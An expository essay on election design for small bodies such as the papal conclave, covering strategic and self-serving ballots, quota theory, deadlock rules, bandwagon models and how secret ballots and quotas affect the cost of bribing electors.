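Colleagues of a different rank gave higher ratings to people who had met the requirements, while rivals rated those people about 0.33 points lower than people who had not. Huang and colleagues describe this as marking down the strong and favouring the weak. But by their estimates, rivals rated qualified colleagues only 0.06 points lower than other raters did, so most of the distortion came from generosity to colleagues who were not yet a threat. Because only relative position counted, praising the weak hurt the strong as much as criticism would have, and was easier to defend. An elector with one vote can do the same by giving it to a colleague who has no chance of winning.

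Rivalry may not explain all of this, because the ratings don't come from an experiment. People of the same rank may be friends or know things about one another that the promotion requirements don't capture.

Even so, the distortion hardly affected promotions on average, because most ratings came from people of other ranks. When Huang and colleagues simulated promotions without the same-rank ratings, the average chance of promotion changed by 0.03 percentage points. Nearly half of the employees saw no change, and the rest split almost evenly between gains and losses. Adding electors who are not in the running therefore limits the damage without a special counting rule, but a conclave cannot benefit from this because every elector is a possible pope.

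### Favours for friends and relatives

Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, tested how people judge neighbours they know well. They put 1,345 owners of tiny businesses in Amravati, India, into groups of about five and asked each owner to rank the whole group, including themselves, on matters such as profits, income and assets. They told half of the groups that the rankings were only for research, and the other half that whoever came top in a ranking would get extra tickets in a lottery for $100 grants.

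With grants at stake, the correlation between the rankings and the truth was 30% to 34% lower, though the possible advantage was tiny. Everybody started with 20 tickets and could earn at most four more, which would raise a person's chance from 20% to about 23% in a group of five with one grant. The prospect of extra tickets was enough to distort participants' answers, even though they did not know how many they could earn.

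Voters who were in the running favoured themselves, their relatives and their close friends. An impartial rule deals only with people favouring themselves. Olckers and Walsh cite similar favouritism among village chiefs distributing food subsidies and committees approving local loans. Venice's ban on relatives' votes works for family ties because everybody knows about them. Friendships are harder to see, but Hussam and colleagues identified them by asking each member to name the closest peer of everyone else in the group, so nobody had to declare their own friendships. A body of electors could do this before deciding who should abstain.

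Neighbours' rankings helped identify the entrepreneurs who would gain most from a grant. Hussam and colleagues gave grants to a random third of the entrepreneurs and found that the average recipient's monthly profits rose by about 9.5% of the grant. For recipients whose neighbours had ranked them in the top third when nothing was at stake, the rise was between 24% and 30%. Masetto and Ubfal (2023) rechecked the data in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs* and found the results robust.

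### Honest mistakes and lies that fail

Some inaccurate ballots are honest mistakes. Even without a bonus, about a fifth of the counts by Carpenter's students differed from the letter carrier's, although nobody gained from a wrong number and the average pile held about 14 envelopes. Judging a colleague's fitness for office is much harder than counting envelopes. Olckers and Walsh report that when researchers asked people in Abidjan to rank their neighbours by wealth, the answers were often circular and only weakly related to other measures of wealth. In another study, residents agreed about who was needy, but their rankings reflected long-term circumstances and missed who needed help immediately. Agreement among electors is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

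Electors who have worked together should make fewer of these mistakes. Awadey, Boudreau and Davies (2026), in *Embedding peer interactions in business support programmes to generate information*, report early evidence from Ghana that networking events give business owners useful knowledge of one another. This supports holding meetings before the vote, as the conclave does.

Dishonest ballots can also fail to help the people who cast them. In *Catch Me if I Can*, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020) had 55 students at Carnegie Mellon University play a game with 20 positions. Each player had a secret value from 1 to 20 and ranked four other players whose values they could see. The final order depended on everybody's rankings, and players were told to lie in whatever way would improve their own place.

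Suppose a player with value 10 has to rank players with values 16, 12, 7 and 2. The honest order is 16, 12, 7, 2. Reversing it brings no gain on average, because it pushes down strong players who were going to finish ahead anyway and helps weaker players close behind. Even so, half of the players whose strategy the researchers could identify reversed the order in the first round. A better lie puts the nearest rivals last, which gives 2, 16, 7, 12.

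Players received feedback after each round, and 96% of those classified were using the better lie by the fourth. Complexity therefore gives much more protection to a body whose electors vote once than to one that votes repeatedly and announces the totals each time. That protection also depends on the ballot, since under plurality a voter needs no practice to leave the closest rival off. The game shows only how well people can lie when asked to, because the instructions removed any moral objection.

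### What vote counts from a conclave can show

None of these studies involves a high office. In 2004 Toman tried to separate sincere from strategic voting in papal conclaves by studying the vote counts. Cardinals swear to keep the ballots secret, so the counts come from diaries and leaks, which may be incomplete or wrong.

Even perfect counts would not show why electors changed their votes. Suppose that the first ballot in a conclave of 133 gives three cardinals 50, 43 and 40 votes, and the second gives them 70, 23 and 40. Twenty supporters of the second man may have switched to the first because they thought their own candidate could not win, or because they took the first man's lead as evidence that he was the better choice, which would be sincere voting. The totals would be the same either way, and they would also not show any switches that cancelled out.

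The pattern of votes over many ballots helps somewhat to distinguish strategic voters from those who learn from the count. Strategic voters should mostly leave candidates who have no chance, while voters who learn from the count might also leave a strong second-placed candidate. But a strong candidate's supporters may also leave to end a deadlock, so conclave counts are weak evidence of how often cardinals vote dishonestly. They cannot replace the experiments, in which someone outside the contest knows the right answer.

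### Checking the ballots

A body can keep its ordinary rule and audit the votes instead of adopting an impartial rule. Olckers and Walsh describe several kinds of audit. An organiser can investigate only where two reports conflict, as when someone claims to be poor and a neighbour disagrees. A teacher whose students grade one another can secretly grade a few assignments and give those to every student. The students then have to grade everything carefully, because they don't know which assignments the teacher has graded. Organisers can also require evidence for each claim, which limits how much people can exaggerate.

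All of these methods work best when there is a fact to check, such as whether a candidate completed a project, rather than a judgment about who would make the best president. Investigating disagreements is also unfair when honest errors are common, because it treats people who saw different things as suspects.

Stelmakh and colleagues designed a statistical test that looks for self-serving ballots across a whole group. It applies when each person ranks a few randomly assigned colleagues, and it works in three steps:

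1. For each elector, calculate the place that the elector gets with the ballot they actually cast. Subtract the average place they would have got if they had ranked the same colleagues at random. With four colleagues there are 24 possible rankings. An elector who finishes ninth but would have averaged tenth scores −1.
2. Add up the scores. Honest ballots help their authors about as often as they hurt them, while successful lies push the total down.
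3. Recalculate the total many times, each time pretending that the ballots came from different electors, chosen so that nobody appears to have ranked themselves. If the real total is lower than about 95% of these, report manipulation.

The third step works because an honest ballot does not depend on who cast it. If colleagues are assigned at random and electors' errors are unrelated to their own quality, the test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time under any rule for turning the rankings into a result.

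Its power to detect lies depends heavily on having an independent ranking to compare with. Stelmakh and colleagues applied the test to groups of 20 from their game, in which nearly everyone was lying, with and without the true order:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected, with the true order | 61% | 57% | 87% | 100% | 9% |
| Detected, without it | 17% | 2% | 16% | 1% | 8% |

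Detection improved as the students learned to lie well, because the test finds only lies that succeed. It was poor in the fifth round, when the students played one another instead of honest computer players. Stelmakh and colleagues attribute this to an unlucky assignment of players, since simulations with many other assignments gave much better detection. Without an independent ranking, the test was hardly better than chance in this game, although a body could combine results from several years.

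The independent ranking does not have to be perfect. In simulations, the test still worked when the ranking put two players whose values differed by three in the wrong order about a quarter of the time, so a rough list from an outside panel might be enough.

But the test cannot help a conclave, or any small committee in which everybody judges everybody else. Its third step treats a ballot as if it came from someone the ballot does not rank, and when each elector ranks all the others, the only such person is its real author. That leaves nothing to compare the real total with, so the test never detects manipulation, however blatant. A society of 20 could use it if each member ranked four others. The test also cannot identify who manipulated their ballots, so the result can justify changing the rules but not punishing anyone. Its best use is probably to help a large body decide whether it needs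 an impartial rule, as Stelmakh and colleagues suggest.

### Paying for honest answers

A designer can also reward truthful reports, even when nobody knows the truth, by comparing people's answers with one another. Hussam and colleagues did this with the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which Witkowski and Parkes invented in 2012.

In its simplest form, each person answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a certain colleague is reliable, and also predicts what share of the others will say yes. A prediction y earns 2y − y² points if a randomly chosen person says yes and 1 − y² if that person says no. People maximise their average points for the prediction by giving the share they actually expect.

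To reward honesty on the first question, the method takes another participant's prediction, y, and raises it by a small amount δ if you said yes or lowers it by δ if you said no. You then earn points for how well the adjusted prediction fits a third participant's answer. If you think that the third person will say yes with probability p, then saying yes instead of no changes your expected points by

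4δ(p − y).

So you should say yes if you think yes is more likely than the second participant predicted. If everybody else is honest and everyone started with the same beliefs, someone who privately thinks the colleague is reliable expects more yes answers than someone who doesn't. The second participant's prediction therefore cannot be higher than yours if you think the answer is yes, or lower than yours if you think it is no. Either way, an honest answer earns at least as much on average as a lie.

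Hussam and colleagues did not explain this formula to the entrepreneurs, but told them that truthful people would earn about 100 rupees more on average, two-thirds of a typical day's wage. The payments made people's rankings of others substantially more accurate and reduced favouritism towards relatives and close friends, but did little to make their rankings of themselves more accurate. Making people show their rankings to the group did not improve accuracy when grants were at stake.

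The method has three weaknesses for a body of electors. It assumes that electors start with the same beliefs, which is unlikely if they belong to factions. A group can also cheat by agreeing that everyone will say yes and predict that everyone else will, so that each member earns the maximum reward. Finally, the reward for honesty has to outweigh what an elector could gain by lying. If a lie raises an elector's chance of winning by 20 percentage points and the office is worth $50,000 to that elector, the reward for honesty has to be at least $10,000 more than the reward for lying. In Amravati the extra tickets were worth about $3 at most, so a payment of less than $2 could plausibly make a difference.

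Payments therefore suit small prizes and questions on which people share some knowledge. Olckers and Walsh point out that paying for truth makes little sense when a report is pure opinion, because electors can always say they meant it. A larger body could still pay members before the vote to answer factual questions about the candidates, then pass the results to electors who cannot win.

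## Setting the quota and breaking deadlock

The quota determines how much harm a few dishonest or stubborn electors can do, because withholding votes from a strong rival works only if it leaves the rival short of the quota. In a body of 133, it takes 67 electors to block a candidate who needs 67 votes, 45 to block one who needs 89, and only 14 to block one who needs 120. But with a low quota, someone who wins with 67 votes may face 66 colleagues who all wanted the same other person.

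The Catholic Church has required two-thirds since 1179, when the Third Lateran Council met after a schism in which Emperor Frederick I had named three rival popes. A winner with two-thirds has at least twice as many supporters as opponents, which leaves the losers little hope of setting up a pope of their own. Rival factions of cardinals have not elected different popes at the same time since then. (In 1378 the same cardinals chose both rivals, one after the other.)

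### Stable and electable candidates

In Ponsatí and Zápal's model of papal elections, n electors choose among k candidates and keep voting until somebody has Q votes. Each elector ranks the candidates and finds some acceptable, meaning the elector would rather elect them than keep voting forever. A candidate is electable if at least Q electors find that candidate acceptable, and stable unless Q or more electors prefer the same alternative. Stability matters because a leader whom Q electors would replace may spend the whole term holding on to power.

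Suppose one elector ranks three candidates a, b, c, another ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b. Each refuses only their last choice. With a quota of two, every candidate is electable but none is stable, because two electors prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Raising the quota to three makes every candidate stable, but none is electable because a different elector refuses each one. In any body, raising the quota can add stable candidates but not remove them, and can remove electable candidates but not add them.

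Whatever the electors' rankings, a stable candidate is certain to exist if and only if

Q > n(k − 1)/k.

To see why, suppose that nobody is stable, so that each candidate has a rival whom at least Q electors prefer. Moving from each candidate to that rival must eventually lead back to someone already visited, which makes a circle of m candidates, where m is at most k. At least Q electors hold each of the m preferences in the circle, so together the electors hold at least mQ of them. No elector can hold all m, since that would mean ranking a candidate above himself, so the n electors hold at most n(m − 1). The circle therefore requires Q ≤ n(m − 1)/m ≤ n(k − 1)/k. If Q is no higher than n(k − 1)/k, circular rankings like those of the three electors can leave nobody stable.

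Now let aᵢ be the number of candidates whom elector i accepts. An electable candidate is certain to exist if and only if

Q < (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)/k + 1.

If nobody is electable, at most Q − 1 electors accept each of the k candidates, so there are at most k(Q − 1) acceptances in all. If the total is larger, at least one candidate reaches Q.

Even when both conditions hold, the stable candidate and the electable candidate may be different people. Ponsatí and Zápal give an example with five electors and a quota of four:

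| Elector | Ranking | Accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | a, b, c | all three |
| 4 | b, c, a | b and c |
| 5 | c, a, b | only c |

The quota lies between the limits of 3.3 and 5. Candidate a is stable, because only two electors prefer c to a and only one prefers b to a, but a is not electable, because only three electors accept a. Four electors accept b and five accept c, so both are electable, but neither is stable, because four electors prefer a to b and four prefer b to c.

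If either elector 4 or elector 5 became willing to accept a, then a would be both stable and electable. Lowering the quota to three would also make a pass both tests, and raising it to five would make c pass both. So a designer cannot tell from this example which way to move the quota.

Guaranteeing that some candidate is both electable and stable requires a further condition. Either at least Q electors accept everybody, or the vote has to be unanimous, or no elector refuses more than one candidate. In the last case, if an electable candidate is not stable, Q electors prefer somebody else, who cannot be the last choice of any of them. These electors refuse at most their last choice, so they all accept the new person, who is therefore electable too. If Q is above the limit for stability, repeating this step never leads back to an earlier candidate, so it must end with someone who is both electable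 and stable.

### Why two-thirds suits three candidates

If there are three candidates and each elector refuses exactly one, the two limits become

2n/3 < Q < 2n/3 + 1.

At most one whole number lies between them. It is 89 for the 133 electors of 2025 and 77 for the 115 electors of 2005 and 2013, and these were the quotas used.

If n is divisible by three, no whole-number quota fits. With 132 electors, the quota would have to lie strictly between 88 and 89. Suppose the 132 form three camps of 44 with the circular rankings described above. With a quota of 88, nobody is stable, because each candidate has a rival whom 88 electors prefer. With a quota of 89, nobody is electable, because only 88 electors accept each candidate. Present church law requires 88, which secures an electable candidate. Pius XII's rule of two-thirds plus one would have required 89, which secures a stable one. Four of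 the eleven conclaves since 1900 had a number of electors divisible by three. A designer can avoid the problem by appointing five electors with a quota of four, or seven with a quota of five, instead of six or nine.

The answer of two-thirds depends on there being three serious candidates. If each of 133 electors still refuses exactly one candidate, the same formulas give a different quota for each number of candidates:

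| Serious candidates | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota that guarantees someone both stable and electable | 67 | 89 | 100 | 107 | 120 |

Whether a quota can guarantee both properties also depends on how willing the electors are to compromise. No quota does if each elector accepts only one of three candidates, but any quota from 89 to 133 does if they all accept all three.

Ponsatí and Zápal argue that conclaves often come down to three candidates. They cite accounts of the first ballot in 2013, in which Angelo Scola had 30 votes, Jorge Bergoglio 26, Marc Ouellet 22 and the next man ten. In 2025, exactly three men also had more than 20 votes on the first ballot. It is harder to check whether each cardinal found two of the three acceptable, because ballots show only whom people voted for. The theorem is therefore a good reason to think a two-thirds quota is sensible for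 a conclave, but a weak reason to copy it in a body that usually has five or six serious candidates.

### The 64% rule

Ponsatí and Zápal allow electors to rank candidates in any way, so the quota has to rise with the number of candidates. Real electors' opinions may be more alike. In *On 64%-Majority Rule*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) showed that if opinions are similar enough, a quota of 64% rules out circles however many candidates there are. They assume that each elector has an ideal position on the issues and prefers whichever candidate is closer to it, and that these positions are spread around a common centre without separate clusters (technically, their density is concave). In *Aggregation and Social Choice* (1991), they proved under broader conditions that no challenger can get 64% of the votes against the average elector's favourite candidate.

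Suppose there are two issues and the electors' ideal positions fill a triangle evenly. A challenger very close to the average position wins the electors on one side of a line that passes almost through that position. The split is most unequal when the line is parallel to one side of the triangle. It then cuts off a smaller triangle two-thirds as tall, which contains (2/3)² = 4/9 of the electors, so the challenger gets at most the other 5/9, or 55.6%. With d issues and an even spread, the largest possible share is 1 − (d/(d + 1))^d, which rises towards 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%, as the number of issues grows.

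The result can fail when electors are clustered. Suppose a third of them are at each corner of a triangle. Any position a candidate takes lies off the line through at least one side, and the nearest point on that line is closer to the electors at both ends of the side. Two-thirds of the electors therefore always prefer some possible challenger, so no candidate is stable under a quota of exactly two-thirds.

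Coggins and Perali applied the theorem to Venice, where the doge needed 25 of 41 votes. That is 61.0%, slightly below the 63.2% needed for the full guarantee, which would take 26 votes. If opinion is evenly spread, 25 votes are enough for up to seven issues. But Venice's electors came from rival families and often formed factions, and the theorem assumes that voters are not divided in this way. It seems better to credit the quota with forcing factions to bargain than with satisfying the formula.

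Lower quotas can look sufficient if electors' rankings are assumed to be random. Under that assumption, *The Probability of Condorcet Cycles and Super-Majority Rules* finds that cycles become rare once the quota passes about 53%. Tovey's *Probabilities of preferences and cycles with super majority rules* (1997) shows that they become rare with any quota above one half. This is because nearly every comparison between two candidates in a large random population splits the electors almost evenly, so hardly any candidate has the required majority over another. The result therefore offers little reassurance for a small body with real factions.

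### How the conclave has dealt with deadlock

The two-thirds rule caused long deadlocks in its first century. Reese (2022), a Jesuit commentator, describes a vacancy of a year and a half that ended in 1243, after the people of Rome had locked the cardinals up. Another lasted three and a half years. In 1271 the people of Viterbo locked the cardinals in, tore the roof off the building and put them on bread and water. The cardinals elected Gregory X, who made locked elections the rule in 1274.

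Confinement did not always work. Four conclaves in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries lasted more than 100 days, and some cardinals in 1549 said they would sooner die in the conclave than vote for the other side. But Reese attributes most of the conclaves that lasted a month or more to wars and unrest in Rome. No conclave has lasted more than five days since 1831.

The ballot once helped the cardinals find a compromise. According to the Center for Election Science, a group that promotes approval voting, cardinals could vote for as many candidates as they liked between 1294 and 1621, and usually averaged one and a half to two names each. Gregory XV then limited each ballot to one name, so it no longer showed whom else an elector would accept.

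In *Universi Dominici Gregis* (1996), John Paul II tried to prevent deadlock by changing the quota. Its timetable allows one ballot on the first afternoon and four a day for the next three days. After a pause of up to a day for prayer and discussion, the cardinals hold up to three series of seven ballots, with a pause between series. This makes 33 ballots, or 34 with the one on the first afternoon. If nobody had won by then, a majority of the electors could lower the quota to an absolute majority, with or without limiting the vote to the two leading names.

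This change affected every ballot, including the first. In a conclave of 115, where the quota was still formally 77, a faction of 58 could vote for its candidate 34 times and then elect him without any other votes. The 58 therefore had little reason to compromise, and the other 57, knowing this, had little reason to hold out. A columnist in the National Catholic Reporter pointed out that if a majority favoured one man on the first ballot, the election could in practice be over.

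Reese believes that this rule made it impossible for a minority to stop Joseph Ratzinger in 2005, the only conclave held under it. That conclave took four ballots, which fits his view but also fits Ratzinger simply being popular. The next two conclaves, which had no such rule, took five and four ballots.

Ratzinger abolished the rule after he became Benedict XVI. Benedict XVI (2007), in *De Aliquibus Mutationibus in Normis de Electione Romani Pontificis*, explained that John Paul II had received many weighty petitions to restore the traditional two-thirds. Benedict XVI (2013) set the present rule in *Normas Nonnullas*. After 33 or 34 ballots, the cardinals spend a day in prayer and discussion. From then on they may vote only for the two men who led the last ballot. Those two may not vote, and the winner still needs two-thirds, which is 88 of the remaining 131 votes in a conclave of 133.

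### What is wrong with two finalists

Benedict's rule stops a bare majority from winning by holding out, but it can also exclude the only person who could win. Suppose 55 of 133 cardinals favour a, 55 favour b and 23 favour c. The supporters of a and b refuse each other's candidate, but everybody accepts c. In an ordinary ballot c could win with every vote. In the runoff between a and b, a can get at most 77 votes, from his 54 other supporters and the 23 who favour c. The same limit applies to b, so neither can reach the 88 needed, however long the voting lasts.

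Under the condition for electable candidates, if each of the 131 voters accepts at least one finalist, at least 44 of them must accept both to guarantee that one finalist can win the runoff.

Mackenzie makes the same objection and adds three others. The law does not say what happens if the last ballot fails to identify two finalists, for example because two men tie for second place. The runoff has no final date, so the deadlock can last indefinitely. A finalist may also die during the runoff. Some cardinals might then argue that the survivor had won, and others might suspect murder, which could cause a schism.

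Reese would return to the plain two-thirds rule and suggests also looking at ranked ballots. After 33 or 34 failed ballots, each elector would list three candidates, and the weakest candidates would drop out one at a time until somebody had two-thirds. In the example, this count would not elect c, because he would drop out first. But if the cardinals could see one another's second choices, they would learn that c was acceptable to everyone and could elect him on the next ordinary ballot. Approval ballots would show more directly that everyone accepted him.

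In *Conclave Insider*, a CERGE-EI interview, Zápal argues that people accept the winner partly because the rules are old and stable, so he would probably leave them alone. This is a good argument for keeping the two-thirds quota, which has lasted with only small changes, but a weaker one for keeping the deadlock rules, which popes have changed twice since 1996.

### Drawing one ballot as a last resort

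Mackenzie suggests ending a deadlock by drawing one ballot at random, the method his theorem on secret ballots singles out. Each cardinal would write a name on a card and seal it. Someone would draw one card, and the others would be burned. Before anyone opened the remaining card, every cardinal would swear to accept the person it named as pope.

To the objection that such a pope might lack the support of two-thirds of the electors, Mackenzie replies that the oath would have committed all of them to support him before they knew his name. He also considers the objection that a man named by nearly everyone could still lose, but thinks this is unlikely to matter in a conclave that has been deadlocked for weeks. To the objection that no pope has ever been chosen by lot, he replies that the apostles drew lots to choose Matthias as Judas's successor.

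The prospect of a draw would also affect the earlier ballots. Suppose 80 of 133 cardinals want a and 53 want b, and each values his favourite at 10, the other man at 0 and a compromise candidate at 7. Under the 1996 rule, a's supporters could get 10 by waiting, so they would refuse the compromise. With a draw at the end, a's supporters could expect only 6.0 by waiting and b's supporters only 4.0, so both sides would do better to accept the compromise.

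But a draw also rewards a faction that is just large enough to block. If 88 cardinals supported a and 45 supported b, the 45 could force a draw and win it about a third of the time. Under the plain two-thirds rule they could also refuse to give way, but they would gain nothing from an endless deadlock. A draw therefore seems most useful to a body that cannot tolerate a long vacancy and whose members would accept a result decided by chance.

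### Lowering the quota over time

Italy's parliament elects the president with a quota of two-thirds on the first three ballots and a simple majority afterwards. A majority faction therefore has to wait only three ballots, compared with 33 or 34 under John Paul II's conclave rules. When the wait is short, the final quota matters most.

Lowering the quota does not guarantee a quick result, because with three or more camps, each may have less than half the votes. According to Ponsatí and Zápal, Italy needed 23 ballots to elect a president in 1971 and 16 in 1992. In 2013 nobody won on the first five ballots, and the deadlock ended only when the sitting president, Giorgio Napolitano, agreed to serve again.

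A designer could stop lowering the quota at 64%, where Caplin and Nalebuff's theorem still gives some protection. But this would hardly help a conclave of 133, since the quota would fall only from 89 votes to 86.

Other bodies keep the same quota and vote until someone reaches it. The US Republican convention of 1880 needed 36 ballots to nominate James Garfield for president. He received at most two votes on each of the first 33 ballots, and he needed 379 to win. The conclave's present rule, which limits the choice to two men at about that point, would have excluded him. In 1924 the Democrats, who then required a two-thirds majority, deadlocked between William Gibbs McAdoo and Al Smith and nominated a compromise candidate, John W. Davis, on the 103rd ballot.

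Repeated ballots without elimination can therefore find a compromise that a runoff would miss, but they can take a long time. Some bodies can stop and try again later. In 2015 the members of the Berlin Philharmonic gave up choosing a chief conductor after 11 hours, and elected Kirill Petrenko a month later. A pause is possible when somebody can run things in the meantime, and it gives electors a chance to consult people who were not in the room.

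### When the more patient side wins

If nobody can leave and the quota stays high, the result may depend on who gives up first. *Conclave* (Kwiek 2014) studies this with two candidates, repeated ballots and electors who are worse off the longer voting lasts. In Ponsatí and Zápal's summary, everyone knows how long each elector is willing to hold out. The electors can then work out which side would give way first, so they elect the other side's candidate immediately.

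Suppose five electors choose between a and b with a quota of four. Three support a and would hold out for one, two and three days. Two support b and would hold out for four and five days. To win, b needs two of a's supporters to give way, which would take two days, while a needs one of b's supporters to give way, which would take four. So b wins on the first ballot, although a majority prefers a. With a quota of three, a would win.

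Kwiek finds that a higher quota moves power from the median elector towards more extreme ones, but that some quotas above a simple majority still give better results overall, because two electors who care a great deal may lose more from a defeat than three who hardly care. Kwiek and Marreiros tested the idea in the laboratory with groups of three who had private preferences and paid for delay. When participants differed in how strongly they could be expected to care, the conclave produced better results than a simple majority.

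The argument treats patience as a sign of how much someone cares. Outside a laboratory, a cardinal may give way sooner because he is ill or has a diocese to run. Zápal mentions that staying can be harder for some electors than for others. A stubborn elector can also hold out for a poor candidate. Giving all the electors equally comfortable conditions would make their patience a better guide to their opinions, but it would also weaken the pressure to agree, which the locked doors were meant to create.

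### How quickly electors agree

Most modern conclaves end long before the deadlock rules apply. *When cardinals strategize* lists how many ballots each conclave took and simulates the voting with cardinals who follow simple rules. After each ballot, a cardinal copies a random colleague with probability p, usually 10%, and switches to the front-runner with probability q. In the version without ideological camps, he also abandons a candidate who has less than 5% of the votes.

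| Conclave | Electors | Ballots | Value of q that best fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 62 | 3 | 40% |
| 1958 | 51 | 11 | 5% |
| 1963 | 80 | 6 | 15% |
| August 1978 | 111 | 4 | 25% |
| October 1978 | 111 | 8 | 10% |
| 2005 | 115 | 4 | 25% |
| 2013 | 115 | 5 | 20% |
| 2025 | 133 | 4 | 25% |

The 2025 conclave had the most electors of the eight and was among the quickest. On 8 May, its second day, the cardinals elected Robert Francis Prevost, who became Leo XIV, on the fourth ballot. In a typical simulation with 133 electors and ten candidates, the winner also needed four ballots, receiving 19, 44, 64 and 97 votes. That simulated winner led the first ballot by one vote.

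The model's fit to real conclaves is weaker evidence than it appears, because the value of q for each conclave was chosen to match its number of ballots. The model's cardinals also never refuse the front-runner for good, so the model cannot reproduce a lasting deadlock. Real cardinals do not always follow the leader. In 2013, Scola led the first ballot but Bergoglio won. Still, the model shows how a modest willingness to switch can end an election in a few ballots.

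Benjamini, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Conclave Process*, study this bandwagon effect mathematically. In their model, the probability that an elector votes for a candidate is proportional to that candidate's last vote total raised to a power α, and voting goes on until it is unanimous. If three candidates have 60, 40 and 33 votes, the probabilities on the next ballot are:

| Strength of the bandwagon | Candidate with 60 votes | Candidate with 40 | Candidate with 33 |
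|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| α = 1 | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| α = 2 | 57% | 25% | 17% |

When α is above 1, each ballot tends to widen the lead, and even a large body agrees very quickly. When α is exactly 1, the typical number of ballots grows in proportion to the number of electors. When α is below 1, each ballot tends to shrink the lead, and the number of ballots grows at least exponentially. A strong bandwagon also gives the early ballots great influence. In a large body, the leader after the first ballot almost always wins if α is above 2, and the leader after the second almost always wins if α is between about 1.41 and 2.

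A two-thirds quota would end the voting sooner than unanimity does, but judging by the model, a designer should still think about what electors learn between ballots. In a conclave, an official reads out the name on every ballot, so everybody knows the totals. Knowing them helps electors unite behind a front-runner, but it also lets a dishonest elector see which rival to leave off the next ballot. A body that wants time for independent judgment could hold its discussions before voting and keep the totals of the first ballot or two secret, announcing only that nobody had won.

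## Protecting electors from bribes, threats and pacts

An outsider who wants to decide an election has to win over enough electors to reach the quota, which in a small body is only a few people. With $1 million, the outsider could offer about $333,000 each to three members of a committee of five, $11,000 each to 89 cardinals, or $2 each to a bare majority of a million voters. The names of a small body's electors are usually public too, so the outsider knows whom to approach.

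Suppose a committee of five needs three votes to elect a candidate, and each elector would lose the equivalent of $10,000 if candidate X won. An outsider can get X elected for about $30,000 by paying three electors slightly more than $10,000 each, or for $5 with a cleverer offer.

### Paying extra for a pivotal vote

The cleverer offer comes from Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*. The outsider promises every elector $1 for voting for X, plus $10,000 if that vote is pivotal. Each elector then faces these results:

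| How many of the other four vote for X | Elector votes against X | Elector votes for X |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | $0 | +$1 |
| Two | $0 | −$10,000 + $10,001 = +$1 |
| Three or four | −$10,000 | −$9,999 |

Voting for X is $1 better in every row, so each elector does it whatever the others do. X gets all five votes, so no single vote is pivotal, and the outsider pays $5. A single elector with the same opinion of X would have charged $10,000.

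Discussion among the electors does not help, because anyone who promises to vote against X still gains by breaking the promise. They would need an enforceable agreement, such as one requiring anyone who votes for X to pay the others a large fine.

The outsider has to see how each elector voted, since otherwise nobody can tell which votes were pivotal. The electors also have to believe the outsider would pay the $10,000, although nobody receives it if the plan works.

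The offer works only if there are more willing electors than the quota requires. If two of the five would never vote for X, the other three are all pivotal and the outsider has to pay them $30,000 in total. With a quota of four, one such elector makes the others pivotal and raises the price to $40,000. If the vote must be unanimous, every elector is pivotal and the price is $50,000, the full harm that X would do to them. In a conclave of 133 with a quota of 89, 44 incorruptible cardinals would be enough to make the offer fail, compared with 66 under a simple majority.

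Dal Bó also suggests letting electors switch to unanimity by secret vote after they have heard the offers. If any three of the five can force the switch, his method of buying the committee costs $30,000. If one elector can force it, the price rises to $50,000, but that elector can also block every candidate.

### What a secret ballot stops

An outsider who cannot see individual votes cannot pay for pivotal ones. A secret ballot also rules out the simpler discount analysed in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024). In that model, the outsider pays the same for a vote whether or not it is pivotal, and electors do not know how much the others dislike X.

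Suppose each elector's loss if X wins could be anything from $0 to $10,000, with all amounts equally likely. To be sure of three particular electors, the outsider has to offer each of them $10,000. If the outsider makes an offer to all five, each elector compares the bribe with the expected loss, which is the actual loss times the chance of being pivotal. If electors accept whenever their loss is below v × $10,000, each accepts with probability v, and the chance that exactly two of the other four accept is 6v²(1 − v)². An elector right at the limit is therefore indifferent to a bribe of

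$10,000 × v × 6v²(1 − v)².

This amount peaks at $2,074, when v = 0.6. If the outsider offers slightly more, the only stable outcome is that everybody accepts. Bribing all five electors then costs about $10,400, roughly a third of the price of bribing three. Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that, with three electors and a quota of two, bribing all three costs 8/9 of the largest possible loss, while bribing two costs twice that loss.

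But a secret ballot does not hide who won. The outsider can promise three electors $10,001 each if X wins, regardless of how they vote. Each elector then never does worse by voting for X, and does better if their vote decides the outcome. This costs about $30,000, so secrecy makes bribery far more expensive but not impossible.

A unanimous result also reveals every vote. Suppose the committee announces its totals, and an outsider promises each elector $1 if X gets all five votes. An elector who expects the other four to vote for X knows that X will win anyway, so joining them earns $1. An elector who expects the others to refuse has no reason to vote for X. The outsider must therefore convince each elector that the rest have already agreed. According to testimony cited in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa similarly tried to convince jurors that he had already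 bought the jury. A committee can prevent this kind of bribe by announcing only the winner.

Open votes are sometimes the better choice. Dal Bó argues for them when electors represent a public that understands the issue and would punish a bad vote severely. An outsider then has to compensate electors for the punishment as well, and the public can remove only those who voted badly. For the committee of five, his model implies that secrecy protects electors better unless each elector's punishment is equivalent to losing at least $15,000. American presidential electors vote on behalf of a public that already knows whom it chose, so open votes suit them. Electors who use their own judgment on matters the public cannot easily assess usually need secrecy.

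### When two outsiders compete

A rival can make bribery more expensive, but may also lead the first outsider to bribe more people. Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, study a buyer whose opponent always has the last chance to win votes back. Suppose the electors do not care who wins and accept the better offer, and the rival would spend up to W to stop X. If the first outsider buys k votes and the quota is q, the rival has to win back k − q + 1 of them. Each elector must therefore cost the rival at least W/(k − q + 1), and the first outsider's total bill is

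kW/(k − q + 1).

For five electors, a quota of three and a rival willing to spend $12,000, this gives:

| Votes bought | Votes the rival must win back | Price of each vote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | $12,000 | $36,000 |
| 4 | 2 | $6,000 | $24,000 |
| 5 | 3 | $4,000 | $20,000 |

Bribing only as many electors as the quota requires is the most expensive way to buy an election, because a rival then needs to win back only one of them. A briber may therefore buy more electors than the quota, so a large majority is poor evidence that an election was clean.

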